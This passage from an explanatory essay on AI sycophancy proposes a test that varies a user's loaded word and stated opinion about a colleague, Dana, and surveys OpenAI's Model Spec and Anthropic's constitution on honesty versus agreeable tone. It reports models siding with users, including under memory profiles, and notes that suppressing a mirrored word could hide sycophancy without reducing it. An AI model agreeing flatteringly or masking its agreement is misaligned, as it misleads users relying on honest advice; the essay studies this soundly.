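A parallel test on models would keep the facts about the meeting the same but vary the user's message. The user would write either "sabotaged" or "criticised", and would either say that Dana should leave the project or express no view. Researchers would record separately whether the reply repeats the user's word and whether it supports removing Dana. They could then distinguish the loaded word's effect on the advice from the effect of the user's stated opinion.

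They could then rerun the test and tell the model not to use the word "sabotage". If it supported removing Dana just as often, less mirroring would have made its sycophancy harder to spot in a transcript but no less frequent.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have had practical reasons to separate a pleasant manner from agreement. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after public concern that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops Claude, now publish documents describing how they want their models to behave.

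OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the company's guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency. The new version drops most of the detailed style rules, and according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now follow users' preferences more closely. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows and how uncertain it is. Together, these suggest that a model may adopt an angry user's informal tone but should still say that the criticism doesn't prove sabotage.

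The Spec also has new guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. That could help a model learn what a team means by "stale". But memory profiles made three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested more likely to take the user's side, so developers would need to check that better knowledge of a user doesn't also bring more agreement. (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed no significant increase.)

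Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Model Spec also describes a goal that, as KIberblick notes, OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models do not yet fully meet.

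Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should be diplomatic in how it tells the truth, but should not sacrifice the truth for diplomacy, and should avoid sycophancy. By that standard, Claude could sympathise about the horrible meeting as long as it also said that Dana may have had a point. The reply "Here is how to respond to the sabotage" is a harder case, because it never says outright that Dana meant harm but gives advice as though that were known.
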